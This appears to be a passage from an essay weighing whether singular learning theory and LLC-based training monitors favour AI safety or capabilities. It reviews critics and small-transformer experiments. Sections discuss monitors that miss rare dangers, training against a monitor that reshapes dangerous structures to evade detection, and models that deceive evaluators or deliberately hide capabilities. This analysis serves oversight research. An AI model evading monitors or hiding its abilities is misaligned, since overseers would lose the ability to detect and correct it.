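| Training method | Used for capabilities | Used for alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token | Text from the internet | Demonstrations of how an assistant should respond |
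| Reinforcement learning | Automatic checks of answers to math and coding problems | Preferences between pairs of responses |
| Having a model revise its own training data | Math and coding problems | A written set of moral principles |

An audience member asked Hoogland why data mattered more than computing power or model size. He said that one architecture trained on different datasets produces completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn very similar representations. He concluded that data controls a model's values as well as its capabilities, and that alignment consists of choosing the right data.

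If that is correct, a tool that shows which data produce which structures does not inherently favor safety over capabilities. An advocate can reasonably reply that alignment researchers have more use for another way to judge their data, because alignment results are harder to check. But that argument depends on what each field lacks, as Murfet's argument about theory did, and no longer on a difference between watching for danger and optimizing performance.

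Resolution gave a similar caveat about SLT in 2026. The theory might supply "the knobs" (when to intervene) but not the behavior to aim for, which Resolution hoped would come from scalable oversight.

A capabilities team already knows its goal, which is a lower loss or a higher benchmark score. If it and an alignment team received the same new way to control a model on the same day, the capabilities team could use it at once, while the alignment team might have to wait for research on scalable oversight, which is unfinished. Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that none of the scalable oversight methods now in use is certain to work at scale. The delay would be shorter where the goal is to prevent a specific fault. People can decide that a model should not deceive its evaluators without a full account of good behavior, so the detection argument of 2023 depends less on other research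 than the later plan to write structure does.

The overlap is visible in *Learning Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda. It includes the hope of forecasting when a model will develop scheming tendencies, so that developers can intervene before any harm is done and before they have spent the money on training. Its questions include whether LLCs measured during training can predict transitions in a model's capabilities or honesty, what determines the exponents in scaling laws, and why some learning rates work better than others. Good answers to the last two questions would help anyone who trains large models.

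### What a monitor and a trainer need

Even if the tools don't inherently favor safety or capabilities, they may be easier to use for detecting danger than for improving performance. Suppose a network's LLC rises sharply at step 40,000 of training. An overseer can save a copy of the network, test it more thoroughly and pause the run without knowing how to improve the model. An engineer learns only that something changed, and to improve performance must still find out whether the new structure is useful, work out which data would make it form sooner or more strongly, and show that the benefit holds in a larger model.

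The result must also beat the methods engineers already use. They can train several small models on different mixtures of data and see which has the lowest loss, which is cheap and comes close to measuring what they want. Suppose that structural measurements let a trainer make the right choice of data 55 percent of the time, and that each choice makes training 1 percent more or less efficient. The average gain per choice is

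0.55 × 1% − 0.45 × 1% = 0.1%

The gains from a hundred such choices would compound to about 10 percent, which is worthwhile in an expensive run. But if a method that needs little compute already gets 54 percent of choices right, it gains 0.08 percent per choice, and the new measurements add only another 0.02 percent.

Measurement itself takes compute. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) estimated LLCs for Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, using sampling chains of 100 steps each. If a sampling step takes as much compute as a training step, one chain takes 0.1 percent of the compute of a 100,000-step training run, which cancels the trainer's average gain. A trainer could reduce this overhead by measuring a much smaller model, provided the findings carried over, and by using the same data in several later runs.

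Monitoring also takes a lot of compute. One 100-step chain at each of 1,000 checkpoints (saved copies of the network) takes 100,000 steps, as many as the training run itself. The overseer would have to check fewer copies or use smaller batches. But developers may sometimes accept much slower methods for the sake of safety, whereas a technique for making training more efficient cannot be ten times slower than the training it replaces. Irving told 80,000 Hours that a temporary pause in the race between companies might let them use alignment methods that are two to ten times slower, but thought this would be hard if the companies kept racing.

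The best reason to expect these tools to favor safety is that overseers have worse alternatives than engineers do. Engineers can easily check the loss, which measures average performance directly, while overseers' easiest option is a behavioral test. If the position paper is right, such tests fail when a model performs well in training for the wrong reasons, so a tool of a given quality would add more to what overseers know than to what engineers know.

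### Rare dangers and average gains

That advantage matters little if the monitor cannot detect rare dangers. Suppose an overseer examines 1,000 checkpoints, and dangerous structures form at two of them. The monitor raises an alarm for 90 percent of the dangerous checkpoints and 5 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | 2 | 998 | 1,000 |
| Expected alarms | 1.8 | 49.9 | 51.7 |

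Only 1.8 of the 51.7 alarms, about 3.5 percent, are true. A developer who abandoned the run at every alarm would almost always do so unnecessarily. For half the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.18 percent.

The monitor could still help investigators decide where to look, as Hoogland and colleagues proposed. It cuts the checkpoints that need close examination from 1,000 to about 52, while 52 checkpoints chosen at random would include a dangerous one only about a tenth of the time. But someone then has to tell the two real dangers from the 50 false alarms. If the dangerous structure does not affect behavior in tests, more behavioral tests will not help. The investigators need a reliable way to read the structure itself, and they have to apply it about 50 times in every run.

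Misses are worse. If misses are independent, the monitor has a 19 percent chance of missing at least one of the two dangerous structures. It may catch a persistent structure at a later checkpoint, unless the method cannot detect that structure at all. The trainer in the earlier example chooses wrongly 45 percent of the time and still comes out ahead, because each mistake loses only 1 percent and later successes make up for it. Catching one dangerous structure does not make up for missing another. UK AISI similarly argues that, in deployment, safety arguments based on average behavior give little assurance if an attacker can force a model into rare but unsafe states.

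The LLC is itself based on an average. Its estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss when one perturbs the weights, and nβ was set to 10 for Pythia-6.9B. Suppose the perturbations disable a structure and add 5 to the loss on every token that depends on it. If one token in 100 depends on the structure, it contributes 10 × 5/100 = 0.5 to the estimate. If one token in a million does, it contributes 0.00005, which is far too little to notice. A structure that mattered only in rare, dangerous situations could easily contribute this little.

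Chen and Murfet studied this limitation mathematically. They broke the distribution of text down into patterns of different strengths, called modes, and proved that under certain assumptions LLC estimates barely respond to modes below a threshold. For pairs of tokens, the strength of a mode is the square root of the pair's probability, so the mode for a pair that is 10,000 times rarer is 100 times weaker. They concluded that in practice an LLC estimate describes the landscape for a simplified version of the data without the weak modes.

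The threshold can be adjusted through β, the inverse temperature, which sets how strongly the sampling procedure responds to the loss. Raising β makes weaker patterns detectable, and Chen and Murfet compare β to a resolution control. Researchers had made little use of this control, mostly choosing a value that made the sampling work.

The proof also requires that the loss surface not curve too sharply. With the Pythia-6.9B settings, a measure of the curvature has to stay below 30, but the only comparable figure found was 150, for an image network with 270,000 parameters. The proposed adjustment is to halve nβ and double the strength of the pull toward the trained weights, which would raise the limit to 120. But lowering β also makes the measurement coarser, and so less suited to finding rare structures.

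An overseer can instead use the instrument to watch for a particular danger. Hoogland explained that a susceptibility can track any measurable property of a model, such as how easily users can trick it into breaking its rules. The measurement then no longer averages over all text, so a rare behavior can dominate it. The overseer has to know what to look for and have examples that bring it out, so this would suit known dangers better than unexpected ones.

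### Large transitions and small ones

Murfet had anticipated part of this problem in 2023, in the comments on Timaeus's launch announcement. He wrote that if large language models go through many transitions, these probably vary in scale, and researchers will find the largest first. The onset of in-context learning is a large transition because it changes how the whole network computes. In a small one, a network may begin to represent one more feature by packing it in among others. Murfet compared studying small transitions to probing matter at small length scales, which requires high energies and more sophisticated instruments.

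Murfet was partly reassuring a commenter who had worried that a detector would go off constantly. He replied that small transitions are too hard to see to overwhelm anyone. But he also described how this difficulty might make the agenda fail. There could be a few large transitions that are easy to see even without new ideas, and nothing between those and very small ones. If every transition that matters for alignment is very small, studying them would take a great deal of computing power, very sophisticated ideas, or both.

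The commenter then asked whether the large transitions plausibly correspond to important gains in capability, and Murfet agreed that the group thought so. On this view, the easiest structures to detect are the ones capabilities researchers care about most, while those that matter for alignment may be the hardest to detect.

The LLC gives capabilities researchers little advantage in detecting visible transitions, however, because they would already notice a large gain in ability from the loss or benchmark scores. Overseers also want to know about sudden gains, since a new ability may be dangerous, but they too can often find them with ordinary tests. Structural measures such as the LLC are most useful when those methods show nothing, which can happen when a new circuit serves only one small task.

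A tool that reveals only some of these small structures would help engineers sooner than overseers. Engineers can work with whichever structures it reveals, because each improvement adds to average performance. Overseers need to find the particular structures that are dangerous, so seeing a tenth of the structures gives them little assurance. If researchers could eventually see nearly all of them, the balance might reverse, because engineers would already have used the most valuable ones and overseers would have grounds for confidence.

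By 2025, Murfet thought researchers would need more sensitive tools to detect changes in large models during training. He told The Cognitive Revolution that nobody expected hundreds of clear steps in these models' loss curves or in other measurements. Their training looks fairly uniform as a whole, so researchers would have to tune their tools to different kinds of change.

Detecting transitions earlier would also help both safety and capabilities. An overseer could stop a training run before a dangerous ability was complete, and an engineer could continue a run that appeared to have stalled, knowing that a useful ability was forming. In a comment on the founding agenda, Mikhail Samin asked whether researchers could see an algorithm taking shape in a network before it suddenly began to work, and whether this would advance capabilities. Murfet replied that performance on training and test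 data lags behind a transition. He said that in a toy model the learning coefficient seemed to show earlier that a transition was underway, but he did not know whether this was early enough to catch a structure as it started to form. He did not address the question about capabilities.

### What happens when developers train against a monitor

A monitor can inform developers without affecting how they train, but the 2023 argument also included preventing dangerous structures, which requires changing the training. One obvious method is to add a penalty to the loss whenever the monitor's score rises. Gradient descent can then lower the penalty either by removing the dangerous structure or by changing it into a form the monitor doesn't detect. The second may be easier if the structure also helps the network predict its data.

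The degeneracy of neural networks suggests that there may be many ways to hide a structure without changing what it does.

Irving described the general problem to 80,000 Hours with an example from the board game Go. If developers train a Go model only to beat an opponent of fixed strength, it learns tricks that work against that opponent and then loses badly to a stronger one. A system optimized hard enough against any imperfect measure of success will score well on the measure and do poorly at the real task.

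Discarding suspicious models is a milder form of the same pressure. Suppose a developer trains 100 models, 20 of them dangerous, and discards every one that sets off the monitor described above. On average, two dangerous models and 76 harmless ones remain, so the dangerous share falls from 20 percent to about 2.6 percent. But the monitor missed the two dangerous models that remain, and if it did so for a systematic reason, running it again will not find them. Gradient descent applies much stronger pressure, because it adjusts the network at every step in whatever direction lowers the penalty.

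Engineers who train for a low LLC, hoping to improve generalization, face the same difficulty, since a network might reach a low LLC in some useless way. But they can check this by testing the model on unseen data. When a monitor indicates that a dangerous structure has disappeared, an overseer often has no such independent test, and the monitor was needed because behavioral tests were not enough.

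How much this matters depends on how developers respond to an alarm. If they look for the cause, as Anthropic could when it found that a dataset was missing, they can repair the training data without optimizing the monitor's score. UK AISI asks whether a few interventions at critical moments could control training, or whether developers would need continuous feedback. Occasional interventions would leave a monitor mostly independent of the training process, while continuous feedback based on its score would train the network against the monitor at every step. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the large AI companies' current strategy was partly to watch models closely, including through interpretability, and stop bad behavior as they catch it. He thought this could work, but knew of no strong argument that it would.

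Developers can also keep one monitor out of training and use it only to audit finished models. This preserves its value for the first audit. If a model fails and they retrain until a version passes, they have started selecting for models that evade that monitor as well.

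## Critics who doubt that the theory describes real networks

An overseer who audits a model with the LLC or a similar measurement needs a reason to believe that the measurement reflects what the model has learned. Advocates expect SLT to provide that reason. Its critics accept that Watanabe's theorems are mathematically sound, but doubt that they describe networks of realistic size trained on realistic amounts of data.

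### Whether a low LLC means a simple function

Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalize. If someone fits a polynomial with 500,000 parameters to 50,000 data points, one would expect it to predict new points badly. A network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits does well on new images, even though such networks can often memorize random labels too. Something must steer training toward the functions that generalize. (A reader pointed out that polynomial fits also often improve as one keeps adding terms, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks.)

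The explanation that Skalse was criticizing runs as follows. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on solutions with a low LLC; these solutions compute simple functions; and simple functions generalize. He denied that a low LLC has to mean a simple function, and offered this polynomial with 15 weights as a counterexample:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Suppose the only data point is f(1) = 1. The constant function f(x) = 1 is the simplest fit, but it constrains five weights, while x⁴ constrains only one. Skalse concluded that x⁴ has the lower LLC and that learning would favor it.

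Murfet replied that he was not sure which solution had the lower LLC, but agreed that someone could build a model that behaves this way. He was right on both counts. When the data fix the whole curve, each of the five coefficients adds 1/2 to the LLC, whether its value is 0 or 1, so x⁴ and the constant both have an LLC of 5/2. Only the extra logarithmic factor favors x⁴. But suppose each product becomes a power of a single weight:

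f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂²x³ + θ₃³x² + θ₄⁴x + θ₅⁵

A coefficient of 1 still adds 1/2, while a coefficient of 0 adds 1/4 if it is written as the square of a parameter, 1/6 if it is written as a cube, and so on down to 1/10. The LLC is now about 1.14 for x⁴ and 1.54 for the constant, so x⁴ counts as the simpler function.

A defender of SLT answered that neural networks differ from such polynomials. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is made of straight pieces. If two neighboring pieces line up, the corner between them disappears, and the parameters that set its position can vary without changing the function. A function with fewer visible corners leaves more parameters free to vary in this way, which lowers its LLC. Skalse agreed that a low LLC almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but objected that this is an additional assumption, which SLT does not prove.

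Murfet then separated two questions. He thought SLT came close to answering the first, which is how a model with more parameters than examples can generalize at all. In the same discussion, Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam cited Watanabe's proof that the expected error of Bayesian predictions on new data approaches λ/n as the number of examples, n, grows. A regular model with 500,000 parameters has a λ of 250,000, so with 50,000 examples λ/n is 5, which is very poor. For a network of the same size with an LLC of 500 (an invented figure), λ/n is 0.01.

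The other question is why neural networks have such low LLCs on natural data. Murfet agreed that SLT was far from answering it. He had noticed people at the Berkeley meeting who believed SLT had answered it, and he called Skalse's criticism of the public messaging fair. At the time, he thought SLT was valuable for "understanding phase transitions and emergent structure". Skalse also thought it might help there, for example with grokking, in which a network suddenly generalizes long after it has memorized its training data.

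Advocates still appealed to generalization. In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland said only that the theory answers "some questions" about it. The published summary of his 2025 talk goes further and states that SLT explains why networks generalize, though Murfet had conceded that it did not yet do so.

The safety case now also depends on generalization, so Skalse's objection matters more than it did in 2023. The free energy formula favors a misaligned shortcut over a more accurate aligned solution only if the shortcut has the lower LLC. SLT alone cannot establish whether it does, so researchers have to measure both LLCs in the network they are studying.

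The same gap limits what SLT offers capabilities researchers. Murfet feared that someone might work backward from the theory to a better architecture. Anyone who tried would want to know which architectures have low LLCs on natural data, and so would overseers. Skalse thought it fairly likely that differences between architectures could greatly affect whether a model learns goal-directed behavior.

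### How much data the theorems need

Skalse also objected that Watanabe's theorems concern the limit of infinite data, where classical learning theory already shows that any sufficiently well-behaved learner will generalize. He used the loss min(|x|, |y|) to show how the limit might mislead. This loss is zero along both axes, which cross at the most singular point, the origin. Of the low-loss settings in a square that runs from −1 to 1 in each direction, about 10 percent lie in the smaller square that runs from −0.1 to 0.1, and that share stays the same however low the loss has to be.

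SLT does not cover this loss because the loss has sharp creases, as a ReLU network's loss can. For the smooth loss x²y², which is zero in the same places, the share does approach 100 percent, but very slowly. It is 55 percent for losses below 10⁻⁸ and 76 percent for losses below 10⁻¹⁶.

Murfet regarded whether the limit was relevant as an empirical question. He said the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well with little data, citing the toy model with the pentagon and the hexagon. He left open whether it would be as useful for large language models.

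Dmitry Vaintrob sided with Murfet in 2023, writing under Skalse's post that realistic networks had enough data for approximate singularities to show up in measurements. He later took a much less favorable view of SLT in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He still agrees that, for any fixed network, SLT gives the exact Bayesian answer beyond some amount of data. In the worst case, however, that amount grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. If it only doubled with each parameter, a network with 300 parameters would need more examples than there are atoms in the observable universe. Vaintrob's criticism does not depend on this worst case, because approximations often work with far less data than the theory needs to guarantee that they will.

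He also argues that a small modeling error can remove a singularity. Take the loss x², which does not depend on y and has an LLC of 1/2, and add a tiny term to get x² + 0.000001y². The exact LLC is now 1, the same as for an ordinary bowl. A learner with 10,000 examples could barely detect such a slight slope in y and would behave as if the LLC were still 1/2. With 100 million examples, it would behave as if the LLC were 1. The singular description is useful over a wide range of dataset sizes in this example because the loss is a million times steeper in one direction than in the other. Vaintrob's main claim is that real networks have no such clean gap between large and small effects.

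His most detailed example is low-rank factorization, which approximates a large weight matrix by the product of two thinner ones. Engineers use a version called LoRA to fine-tune models with less computation. The result depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in each of its independent directions. ("Singular" has a different meaning here than in "singular model".) To apply SLT, one treats the small singular values as exactly zero and the others as clearly larger.

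Vaintrob writes that in real weight matrices, most singular values roughly follow a power law, with the i-th proportional to i^−α and α between about 0.3 and 0.5. For example, if α is 0.4 and the largest of 1,000 singular values is 1, the 100th is 0.1585 and the 101st is 0.1579, so there is no natural cutoff between values to keep and values to drop. Setting the last 900 to zero would discard 47 percent of the matrix, measured by the sum of the squared singular values.

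Mathematicians have an exact formula for Bayesian learning in the problem of factoring a single matrix. Vaintrob reports that the SLT prediction does not match even the formula's rate of growth as data accumulate. He omits much of the mathematics and acknowledges that this problem is a sketchy model of training a network.

The other example is modular addition, or clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Vaintrob cites an analysis that used mean-field theory, a method from physics for systems with many interacting parts, and made predictions that experiments confirmed. Each neuron's weights are roughly random draws from one fixed distribution, and the errors average out across neurons. Each neuron then adds a fixed amount to the free energy, and no single point in the landscape determines the total. SLT requires the LLC to be a rational number, but the corresponding quantity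 here is an integral whose value is not rational.

Advocates can partly answer this objection with Chen and Murfet's work on modes. If LLC estimates barely respond to patterns weaker than some threshold, they can behave as though the loss were exactly singular even when it is not. But when the patterns' strengths follow a power law, any threshold is arbitrary, and the estimate keeps changing as the threshold moves.

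If Vaintrob is right, SLT is least reliable for the largest networks, which matter most to both developers and overseers. Predicting scaling laws from SLT, as Hoogland hopes to do, would then be harder, and that was one of the clearest ways the theory could have advanced capabilities. Safety guarantees derived from the exact theorems would also be less reliable. A theory that handled large networks better, perhaps one closer to mean-field theory, could help with both the predictions and the guarantees.

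### Measurements that do not need the theory

Vaintrob is enthusiastic about the experiments that Timaeus and others have carried out under the name of SLT, but he argues that their measurements belong to thermodynamics and would make sense without any singularities. For example, the LLC estimate corresponds to a heat capacity, with the excess loss as energy and 1/(nβ) as temperature. If the average excess loss is λ/(nβ), each unit of temperature adds λ units of energy, and λ is the heat capacity. Physicists can measure this quantity in systems of every kind. LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, used the same analogy to define a "learning capacity", with the number of examples as inverse temperature.

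For the loss x² + 0.000001y², the heat capacity rises from 1/2 to 1 as the temperature falls. An experimenter can report both values without deciding which is the true local learning coefficient (LLC). Susceptibilities do not depend on singularities either, because their derivation needs only the rule that parameter settings with lower loss are more probable.

Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery had used the LLC estimate to study networks that learned modular addition. The estimate tracked the length of a description of each network's learned algorithm, whether the network generalized or memorized. Vaintrob says SLT's prediction fails for this task, so the measurement can be informative even where the theory is wrong. He would like researchers to describe such results in the language of physics, not as confirmations of SLT.

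The idea that solutions occupying more volume are easier to find also appears outside SLT. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025), a sympathetic outsider's reading, mentions that its author had already had similar thoughts about volume and generalization.

### Two responses to the founding agenda

In a retrospective review, Vanessa Kosoy called Hoogland and colleagues' agenda one of the most interesting in AI alignment because it tries to understand deep learning directly, with a powerful mathematical tool. But she thought SLT lacked two key pieces.

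One missing piece is the relation between SGD and ideal Bayesian learning, which is too demanding for any computer to carry out exactly. Kosoy suggested studying a sampling procedure that approaches the Bayesian answer if it runs for long enough. The LLC governs how much data a learner needs, and perhaps some other geometric quantity governs how long such a procedure takes. The other is an explanation of how neural networks differ from singular models in general, much as Skalse had said. With both in place, she wrote, SLT would be "straightforwardly the theory for understanding deep learning".

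Both pieces would interest capabilities researchers. A theory of how long learning takes bears directly on the cost of training, and an account of what makes transformers work so well might help someone improve on them. (It might also show that nothing much better exists, which was one of the possibilities Kosoy raised.)

Kosoy wanted such a theory for alignment, because developers need to know when a model will generalize from its alignment training as they intended. She also speculated that a sufficiently universal theory could help people infer human values from human behavior, since people also learn their behavior. This second use has no obvious counterpart in capabilities research, but it is also further off.

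*Proof idea*, an early sketch, tries to connect SLT to a more familiar notion of simplicity. It proposes that Bayesian learning in transformers is equivalent to a limited form of Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that gives more weight to shorter programs. Its author warned readers not to take it too seriously yet.

John Wentworth argues for focusing on phase transitions because an observer cannot extrapolate through sudden changes. This argument does not depend on SLT, since any method that detects sudden changes would work. Another commenter quoted a proposal to repeat whatever analysis one does on a finished model at several training checkpoints, which adds very little work. Hoogland replied that developmental interpretability differs from this mainly in its emphasis on phase transitions as SLT describes them.

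The emphasis on phase transitions was risky from the start. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged in the agenda that the scientific status of phase transitions during training was unclear, because physicists do not speak of a phase transition in a single particle, and a training run resembles the path of one particle. If singular learning theory's account of these transitions fails, Wentworth's argument still supports watching networks as they train, but it supports the less demanding version of the practice equally well.

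### The search for a use

Someone can believe that SLT is correct and still doubt that it is useful. A commenter on Järviniemi's *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (2024), who reported low confidence and little familiarity with the subject, could not think of any application that seemed both plausible and considerably useful. The commenter thought that understanding SGD better was probably good, and probably better for safety than for capabilities, but that this was a fairly weak reason to pursue the work. In the published experiments, ordinary tests could have answered all the relevant questions. For instance, researchers can find out when a small transformer acquires an ability by testing it for that ability throughout training.

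A mathematician involved in Timaeus's research replied that alignment depends on how networks generalize, because networks with equal scores can differ in whether they do what developers intended. The experiments so far were meant mainly to validate the tools, in settings where researchers could check the results independently. The mathematician also cited a 2023 prediction, based on the free energy formula, that training should include stages when the loss stays about level while the LLC falls. Researchers then found one such stage in small language models and two in transformers trained on linear regression. The loss curve showed little sign of these stages, and in one case standard curvature measures apparently didn't either.

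The commenter accepted that SLT had made correct and nontrivial predictions, but said this did not show that it was useful. A notable improvement in predicting how models behave, even in a limited set of cases, would change the commenter's view substantially. The mathematician agreed that SLT had not yet been proven useful in practice.

Another defender of SLT conceded that people had not yet used it to learn anything deep and concrete about a real trained model that they couldn't have learned by other means. But another participant argued that SLT is one of very few approaches that might allow strong claims about a model before its training is complete. This would matter if a model could be dangerous during training or testing, because waiting to test the finished model would then be risky.

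The commenter guessed that the work favors safety but gave no argument, and the objection applies equally to capabilities. If ordinary tests can replace structural measurements in small models, engineers have as little use for the measurements as overseers do. The advocates need cases where testing fails, most importantly a model that deliberately hides what it can do. The commenter noted that researchers have no such model to study, which makes it hard to build a realistic test of any method for catching one.

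### If the theory is weak

If SLT does not describe large networks, both the safety benefit S and the capabilities benefit C shrink, but not necessarily in proportion. Suppose an accurate theory would add 10 to S and 4 to C, while the measurements on their own add 1 to S and 1.5 to C (all invented figures). If t is the chance that the theory is accurate, the expected net benefit is

(10t + 1) − (4t + 1.5) = 6t − 0.5

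This is 2.5 when t is 0.5, and −0.2 when t is 0.05. If the measurements instead add 1.5 to S and 1 to C, the net benefit is positive for every value of t. So showing that SLT is weak does not show whether the work is harmful or harmless. The weaker the theory, the more the balance depends on whether the measurements alone help safety or capabilities more.

Engineers can use a measurement without knowing why it works, because a trial run will show whether it helped. Overseers can do the same only when they can check what they find. For example, they might use a measurement to look for faults and then confirm each one by other methods, so a false lead would waste little more than time.

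When a monitor detects nothing, an overseer may take this as evidence that nothing dangerous has formed. Nobody can check that inference by trial and error without examples of the danger, so it has to rest on theory. Resolution expresses the hope that a proof can replace a thousand experiments, but this requires theorems whose assumptions hold for the networks that developers train.

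## Experiments that track structure as it forms

Without such theorems, the case for monitoring depends on what researchers have been able to detect. A useful detector would find a structure nobody knew about and help investigators work out what it does, both before the model's behavior revealed it. Researchers have run most of the experiments on one small language model, which has about 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each.

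### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained this model for 50,000 steps on text from the Pile, a public collection. They estimated its LLC at checkpoints throughout training, smoothed the curve, and placed a boundary wherever it leveled off. Then they searched each of the five stages for changes in what the model did and how its parts worked together.

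| Training steps | What changed in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use position in the text |
| 6,500–8,500 | Two heads came to attend to the previous token, the first half of the induction circuit |
| 8,500–17,000 | Two induction heads completed the circuit, and the model began to learn from its context |
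| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

Other researchers had described the induction circuit by 2022, so finding it again tested the method but revealed nothing new about the model. Independent training runs divided into similar stages.

The other model in the study had only about 50,000 parameters. Its prompt contained a few examples of a linear relationship, and it had to predict the next value. After step 40,000, its predictions kept improving for typical inputs but got worse for unusually large ones. The average loss did not show this decline, but the LLC fell noticeably over the same period. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the situation monitors are meant for, in which a model has a fault that its good average performance does not reveal.

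However, the fall in the LLC did not show what the fault was, and Hoogland and colleagues found it by testing the model on large inputs. A falling LLC is also not in itself a sign of trouble, since the LLC fell in the language model between steps 6,500 and 8,500, when a useful circuit was forming. The researchers regard a full theoretical account of these falls as an open problem.

Hoogland and colleagues matched eight of the ten stages to a change in structure or behavior. Some matches are more convincing than others, because a researcher who looks hard enough can find some change in almost any long stretch of training. The most convincing is at the fourth stage of the language model, when the attention patterns of two heads changed together with the model's ability to learn from context.

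They also saw signs of the induction circuit before it worked. During the second stage, the heads that would later form it began to read from and write to the same part of the network's internal workspace, before the model's outputs or attention patterns had measurably changed. An overseer would value such early warning, but the researchers knew which heads to examine because they had seen how training ended.

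### How common transitions are

When Timaeus launched in 2023, it said the strongest criticism of its program was that phase transitions might be rare. Most of the dangerous structures could then form gradually, and an overseer who inspected the network only at transitions would miss them. In 2024 the group shifted its emphasis from phase transitions to developmental stages, which need not begin or end with a jump. Hoogland and colleagues expected changes in larger models to be more gradual but still separated by brief pauses. They also expected only "macroscopic" changes, such as the start of in-context learning, to affect the LLC enough for these pauses to show.

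This answers only part of the criticism. Stages cannot be rare as transitions can, because every training step belongs to some stage. But stages are less useful to an overseer who wants to know when to inspect the model. The stage in which the induction heads formed, for example, lasted 8,500 steps, or 17 percent of the run. A live monitor would also identify each boundary late, because nobody can be sure that a curve has paused until it starts moving again.

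None of these studies measured what share of a large model's structures form in stages that the LLC can separate, so it is still unknown how common transitions are. Advocates have lowered their own expectations, as Murfet's 2025 remarks about large models show. Hoogland and colleagues hoped for more from finer measurements, aimed at particular parts of a network and particular kinds of data.

### Measuring one attention head at a time

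In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) made such measurements on the same 3-million-parameter model. They estimated a separate LLC for each attention head, with all other weights frozen. They could refine the estimate further by changing the data, for instance to only computer code.

Each of the 16 heads gave a curve during training, and heads that did the same job had similarly shaped curves. When the researchers grouped the curves automatically, the groups matched the types they had separately assigned from the heads' behavior. They could not have grouped the heads with confidence from the values at the end of training alone. This is good evidence that following a network through training adds something to the study of the finished model.

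The refined LLC also led to new findings. The two induction heads had nearly identical refined LLC values on ordinary text, but one had a much higher value on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialized in the kinds of repetition found in code. They then switched off each head in turn and looked at the examples where the model's predictions worsened most. As predicted, the examples for that head contained more punctuation and special characters than those for the other head.

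Wang and colleagues made a larger discovery about multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that may have other tokens between them. They suspected that heads in different layers start cooperating on complicated multigrams around the third stage. To test this, they measured every head using the predictions of a one-layer transformer, which can learn only the simpler patterns. Some first-layer heads lost much of their information about simple multigrams, but switching those heads off still harmed multigram predictions.

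Further interventions showed that this was because the first-layer heads had begun to pass information to heads in the second layer, including one that matches nested brackets. Nobody had previously identified this circuit. The refined LLC helped the researchers decide where to look, but they needed other interpretability methods to establish what the circuit did.

They also acknowledged that the estimator assumes the weights sit at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. They were more confident in the order of the values, such as which of two heads is more complex, than in the values themselves.

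### Maps of how a network responds to data

Researchers must choose the data for a refined LLC in advance, while susceptibilities can cover many kinds of tokens at once. Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for the 16 heads of the same model, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. They then used principal component analysis to find the patterns that account for most of the variation in the results.

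The largest pattern separated the beginnings of words from their endings. It accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the first layer and 99 percent in the second. The next largest pattern had positive values for the five heads in the induction circuit and negative values for all the others. The circuit's heads differed from the others in the same way in all four training runs.

This is an impressive recovery of a known structure, but the pattern accounted for only 1.8 percent of the variation in the first layer and 0.4 percent in the second. Someone who did not know about the induction circuit would have had to take such a small pattern seriously and then work out what it meant.

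In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed these susceptibilities through training. They treated each token in its context as a point with 16 coordinates, one for each head. They then flattened the points into a map with UMAP, a method designed to keep near neighbors together. As the induction circuit formed, the tokens it helps to predict moved away from the other tokens.

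In the averages behind the map, susceptibility for repeated sequences began to rise slowly around step 2,000. Two standard tests for induction heads, one of attention patterns and one of behavior, changed mostly after about step 8,500. An observer could have used this lead of about 6,500 steps only if they were already tracking repeated sequences as a separate category. An older measure of how strongly pairs of heads are connected also began to rise around step 2,000, so susceptibilities were not the only early signal.

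The map also revealed a structure that nobody was looking for, a group of blank-space tokens that had separated from the rest by step 9,000 and formed a protrusion by the end of training. The researchers called it the "spacing fin." Tokens farther along the fin had more spaces before them, which suggests that the model had learned to count spaces. Wang and colleagues could not fully explain how it did this. They suspected that the fin was prominent partly because their tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, often made each space a separate token.

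*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applied the approach to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. The paper used susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens to conclude that the model had learned responses to hundreds of patterns, including ways of starting sentences, mathematical notation and code-like syntax. It also reports that this structure persists in models of other sizes.

A list of hundreds of patterns gives an overseer a starting point, but someone still has to interpret each one. A pattern can appear on the map only if the sampled tokens include examples of it. Baker and colleagues' method also takes more computation on larger networks, because it needs a separate round of sampling for every component.

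### Which examples matter, and when

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, studied how training examples affect one another as a model develops. They used the Bayesian influence function, a relative of the susceptibility:

influence of example i on example j = −Cov[ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ]

Here ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ are the losses on the two examples, and researchers estimate the covariance by sampling, as they do for a susceptibility. If parameter settings with low loss on one example also tend to have low loss on the other, the influence is negative, meaning that giving the first example more weight lowers the loss on the second.

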